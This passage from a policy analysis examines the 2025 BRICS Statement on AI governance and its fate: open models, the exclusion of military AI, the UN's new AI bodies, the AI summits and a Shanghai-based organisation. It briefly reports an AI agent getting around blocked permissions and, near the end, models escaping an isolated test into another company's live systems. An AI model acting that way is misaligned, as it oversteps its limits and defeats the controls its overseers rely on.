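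The leaders answer that openness allows researchers and organisations to "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" safe systems. This is a good answer to some problems. A university in Nairobi could check whether a medical model makes more errors in Swahili than in English without asking the developer's permission, and publish a correction. Outsiders may also find security flaws that the developer missed.

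Audits are less effective against deliberate misuse. If a university finds that a downloadable model writes convincing messages for bank fraud, the developer can improve the next version, but fraudsters can keep using the old one. Audits would prevent this only if they took place before the model's release and could delay it, and the leaders ask for neither. Audits also depend on what the developer discloses. Researchers can learn much less about the source of a model's biases if they can download the model but have no record of its training data.

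The conflict is more serious for some models than for others. The leaders favour "resource-efficient, specialized" models, and a small one that identifies crop diseases is of little use to a hacker. A general model that can find and exploit software flaws could help a hacker much more. The Statement sets no capability threshold, which would let governments encourage the crop model while requiring more caution with the general one. The condition about national policies leaves each government to decide which models need more caution, although a model published in one country can be on computers in all the others within hours.

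### What the exclusion of military AI removes

The guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain", so they do not cover autonomous weapons, AI that selects targets, or AI in the command of nuclear forces. In the security chapter of the Rio Declaration, BRICS leaders express concern about nuclear danger but do not mention AI.

The exclusion is also hard to apply, because armies and civilians use the same technology. An army can use a model that counts cattle in drone pictures to look for trucks. The guideline on misuse applies when a criminal uses an AI system to break into a power company's network, but not when a military unit uses the same system for the same attack.

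BRICS was following common practice. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) shows that UN negotiators added a similar limit to their draft on 24 June 2025, twelve days before the Rio summit. The limit remained in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN's new AI bodies. The UN discusses military AI in separate talks. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes those talks as growing in breadth and depth during 2025.

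BRICS members would have had difficulty agreeing on military AI in any case. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records a 2024 committee vote of 165 to 2 for a resolution on the subject, with Russia against and Ethiopia abstaining. In November 2025, Russia and the United States opposed two more such resolutions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). India voted for one of them but rejected any obligations under human rights law in armed conflict (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025, *India's Explanations of Vote*).

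The other resolution demanded human control over the command of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia voted against it about four months after endorsing "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" over civilian AI. France, Britain and the United States also voted against it, which suggests that governments accept the principle of human authority more readily when it does not affect their own arsenals. Russia's vote does not prove that it wants AI to control its missiles.

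The same resistance appeared in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference on the treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most states wanted to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The conference decided by consensus, so the states settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal force. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States. Russia could have blocked BRICS guidelines on military AI in the same way.

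## How did it fit with the UN's work and the AI summits, and what followed?

UN members moved faster on civilian AI than on weapons. In September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future, and called in it for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Diplomats were still negotiating the details of both when the BRICS leaders met in Rio and promised to help put them into operation.

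António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke at the summit's session on AI. According to Scoop's *'Cooperation Is Humanity's Greatest Innovation,' UN Chief Declares At BRICS Summit* (2025), he said that AI could not be "a club of the few" and that developing countries needed a "real voice" in governing it. The leaders made both points in the Statement. Guterres also said that human rights and equity must guide any international arrangement. The leaders included equity in the Statement but did not use the words "human rights".

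### How the two UN bodies work

The General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025. Guterres welcomed the decision as a way to build on the Compact, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* (2025).

The Scientific Panel has 40 members from different regions and disciplines, who do not represent governments or companies. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel writes an annual report reviewing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Assembly asked for reports that inform policy without prescribing it.

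The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which the Panel presents its report and governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next will be in New York in 2027. Two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, coordinate the secretariat.

Neither body can make binding rules. If the Panel found that AI agents often get around blocked permissions, as the hospital-supplies agent did in the earlier example, it could publish the evidence. A health minister could then propose a common test at the Dialogue. But no hospital or developer would have to run the test until a government passed a law or states negotiated a treaty. The weak mandate probably made it easier for governments to agree, since attending a discussion commits them to little.

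At the launch in September 2025, Guterres set three goals: safe and trustworthy systems grounded in human rights, national rules that work together, and open innovation, including open-source tools. The second and third resemble guidelines in the Statement. He also promised that the Dialogue would complement rather than replace work by the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Guterres concluded from it that governments and citizens will lose influence over AI if it keeps advancing without common rules, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that he summarised the Panel's findings as three warnings when he opened the Geneva meeting the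 following week. Two were that a handful of companies and countries hold most of the computing power, data and talent, and that machine-made lies can persuade people as effectively as the truth. The BRICS leaders had named both dangers a year earlier.

Guterres also warned about the speed of AI development, which the BRICS leaders had largely overlooked. He said that AI systems now write code, act online and make choices with less and less human oversight, and that institutions "are not ready for machines that decide". He called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of checking their risks. He also wanted companies to test any system that children can access before deploying it, and to publish their carbon, water and land use. These are only requests, but they are much more specific than anything in the Statement about safety or the environment.

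Funding is coming more slowly than advice. In September 2025 Guterres said he would soon begin consultations on a global fund for AI capacity in developing countries. Ten months later, he told the Dialogue in Geneva that he would shortly submit his recommendations for it. By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training and exchange network. A digital ministry that wants a model in its own language might get help from one of those centres, but as of that meeting it still had no fund to apply to.

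### Did BRICS influence the UN decision?

Brazil presented the UN's new bodies as a success for the Statement. At the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, Norberto Moretti, Brazil's deputy ambassador to the UN, recalled that the BRICS leaders had wanted the UN at the core of AI governance, a belief "now made reality through the Global Dialogue". A strong version of this claim is hard to sustain, because governments had called for both bodies ten months before the Rio summit, and the draft resolution had reached its third revision by 24 June 2025.

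In his speech, which Brazil's foreign ministry published, Moretti also acknowledged four countries outside BRICS. He credited the diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain who led the talks, and thanked Iraq and Kenya for their work at the head of the G77 and China, which he said had "ensured that the Global South had their voices heard". The group statement that Brazil supported that day came from the G77 and China, not BRICS.

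A separate BRICS campaign for the same aims would have added little. Nine of the eleven BRICS members belong to the G77 and China works alongside it, so only Russia is outside. The G77 has more than 130 members, which gives it far more votes in the General Assembly than BRICS has.

Clear evidence of joint action appears only after the decision. In a joint media statement dated 26 September, the BRICS foreign ministers welcomed the two bodies and called for "collective efforts at the United Nations" on AI (BRICS, 2025). The statement shows a common position, but not that the eleven members negotiated together over the summer.

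The Statement may still have helped a little. Natorski found that Russia and Iran had opposed earlier General Assembly resolutions on AI. Seven weeks before the Assembly acted, both governments promised in Rio to help set up the Panel and the Dialogue, which would have made open obstruction awkward. They may also not have wanted to obstruct two bodies that have no authority over them. Shared aims and the BRICS leaders' endorsement of an existing plan better explain most of the agreement between the Statement and the UN decision.

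### A rival to the AI summits?

The leaders' complaint about competing initiatives could apply to the AI summit series, which Britain started outside the UN at Bletchley Park in 2023. South Korea hosted the second summit and France the third.

Brazil took part in such forums. As chair of the G20 in 2024, it included AI in the group's work on the digital economy. Vieira presented Brazil's case at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about two weeks before Lula announced the BRICS project. Brazil seems to have sought support wherever others would listen. In BRICS, it could choose the subject as chair, and neither the United States nor the European Union was a member.

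India then hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February 2026. BRICS Business Magazine's *The Indian Initiative* (2026) notes that no country of the Global South had hosted one before, and treats this as a sign of who will shape the rules in the coming decades, but the choice of host is weak evidence for that. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026), more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed voluntary principles on AI development, access, trust and cooperation. These principles have no more legal force than the Statement, but many more governments have endorsed them.

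The two texts overlap on access and development. In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the participants say that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits, and they list human capital and wider access among their seven themes. They put "multistakeholder engagement" alongside international cooperation, whereas the BRICS leaders insisted on the leading role of governments. India agreed to both texts within eight months, which suggests it did not regard this difference as a matter of principle.

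It is hard to show that the Statement influenced the summit. India had offered at the Paris meeting to host it, before the BRICS text existed, and had its own reasons to put development first. The Statement did not compete with the summit, though. BRICS members objected to fragmentation, but in practice they did not apply that objection to a forum that one of them was hosting. In May 2026 their foreign ministers congratulated India and said they expected the summit to strengthen international cooperation.

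### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China made the objection even harder to defend. On 26 July 2025, twenty days after the leaders adopted the Statement, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and that the organisation will be independent, intergovernmental and based in that city.

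At least four BRICS members signed the agreement: China, Russia, Indonesia and Brazil. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the founders. Kazakhstan also signed, and it, Belarus and Cuba are among the partner countries that BRICS welcomed in the Rio Declaration. The organisation therefore draws heavily on BRICS and countries close to it, but it is not a BRICS body, and BRICS members that stay out have no veto over it.

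The new organisation's stated aims largely duplicate the UN's work. Its founders want to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", and almost the same words could describe the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue is open to all 193 UN members and had first met only nine days before the signing ceremony. The new organisation does not fit easily under the Statement's exception for regional and multistakeholder frameworks, because it is an agreement among states with a worldwide ambition.

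Its supporters can answer that the founders promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and that Guterres attended the signing ceremony. Yicai's Chinese report, *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (2026), includes both points. Neither point settles much, because states often invoke the Charter when they found their own organisations, and a Secretary-General can attend a ceremony without giving the new body any place in the UN system.

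The better argument for the organisation is the practical one that it could fund work the UN has so far been unable to finance. The UN offers universal membership, but its AI fund was still at the recommendation stage in July 2026. China and the other founders could pay for computing time, multilingual data or engineers' training. If they instead wrote technical standards or claimed to represent the world on AI safety, poorer countries would have to staff another set of meetings and choose between two sets of rules. The founders have signed an agreement, but Xinhua's report gives only the organisation's aims and seat, with no budget, programme or powers, so it is not yet clear what they will do.

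### What BRICS did with the Statement after Rio

The foreign ministers have twice promised to implement the Statement. They first did so in September 2025, at the New York meeting where they welcomed the UN bodies. India chaired that meeting as the incoming chair of BRICS. They promised again in May 2026, although they could not agree on a joint statement after two days of talks in New Delhi. *BRICS Meeting Ends Without Joint Statement Due To West Asia Differences* (Husain, 2026) attributes the failure to sharp differences over the conflict in West Asia.

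India issued a text on its own authority instead, as Brazil had done in April 2025. The *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) records one member's reservations on two paragraphs, about Gaza and Red Sea shipping, and none on AI. AI again seems to have been one of the easier subjects for the group to agree on.

But the two promises came with very different summaries of what the ministers wanted. The table compares the two documents' passages on AI, including the later document's separate paragraph on work.

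| Theme of the Statement | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The UN at the centre | repeated, with a welcome for the Panel and the Dialogue | no mention |
| National sovereignty | repeated | no mention |
| Access to AI | "equitable access" to critical resources | "accessibility of AI resources" |
| Help for developing countries | BRICS cooperation on building AI capacity | benefits "especially" for the Global South |
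| Languages and cultures | repeated | no mention |
| Safety | "trustworthy" systems | safety, security, reliability and reducing risks |
| Energy use | no mention | energy-efficient AI |
| Jobs | no mention | displacement and inequality named as challenges |
| Open models, copyright, bias, AGI | no mention | no mention |

The ministers promised to carry out the whole Statement, so its guidelines still applied to subjects they did not mention. Still, the change on the UN is striking. In May 2026 the ministers did not mention the first Global Dialogue, which was less than two months away. They praised India's summit and acknowledged the AI conference in Shanghai, both of which BRICS members had organised. Elsewhere in the document they affirmed the UN's central role in world affairs but only "took note" of the Global Digital Compact.

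In September 2025, the ministers cited General Assembly resolution 78/311 on AI capacity, a reference that negotiators had cut after the April draft. Its absence in July was therefore probably not a lasting defeat for China, the resolution's sponsor. But the phrase "human rights" did not return to the ministers' paragraph on AI in either year, although they used it freely elsewhere in both documents.

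None of these passages sets a budget or deadline for a guideline, or assigns it to a BRICS office. The institutions that now deal with the Statement's themes are outside BRICS, in the UN's Panel and Dialogue and perhaps the new organisation in Shanghai.

The leaders returned to AI at their next summit, in New Delhi. El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) reproduces their general declaration of 12 September 2026. People's Daily's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reports that they recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. India had used nearly the same words in May.

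The Indian newspaper columnist MK (2026) is more critical in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*. MK credits the leaders with commitments on access, safety, security, digital skills and the workforce, but objects that they treated safety as one item in a list and asked for no restraint on the most advanced systems. By then the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped an isolated test and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. MK wants India to propose a temporary pause that outsiders can verify, with independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed levels of ability that trigger more tests or a halt.

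The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the Rio text. Agreement on such a proposal would be hard to reach in BRICS because China could block it. But BRICS is also one of the few forums where India and Brazil can put the idea directly to a government whose companies build such models.

Other BRICS bodies have kept to the theme of access. The members' science academies complain in INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026) that AI capability remains concentrated in a few countries and firms. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) reports that members of the BRICS parliaments, meeting in New Delhi on 27 October, supported equitable access to AI for the Global South.

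China will chair BRICS in 2027 and host the next summit. At the New Delhi meeting, Xi proposed that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI. China, which has models to share, would then be sponsoring one of the Statement's vaguer guidelines. China will also be building up the new organisation in Shanghai that year. As chair, it can put cooperation between that organisation and BRICS on the agenda, though the other ten members would have to agree.
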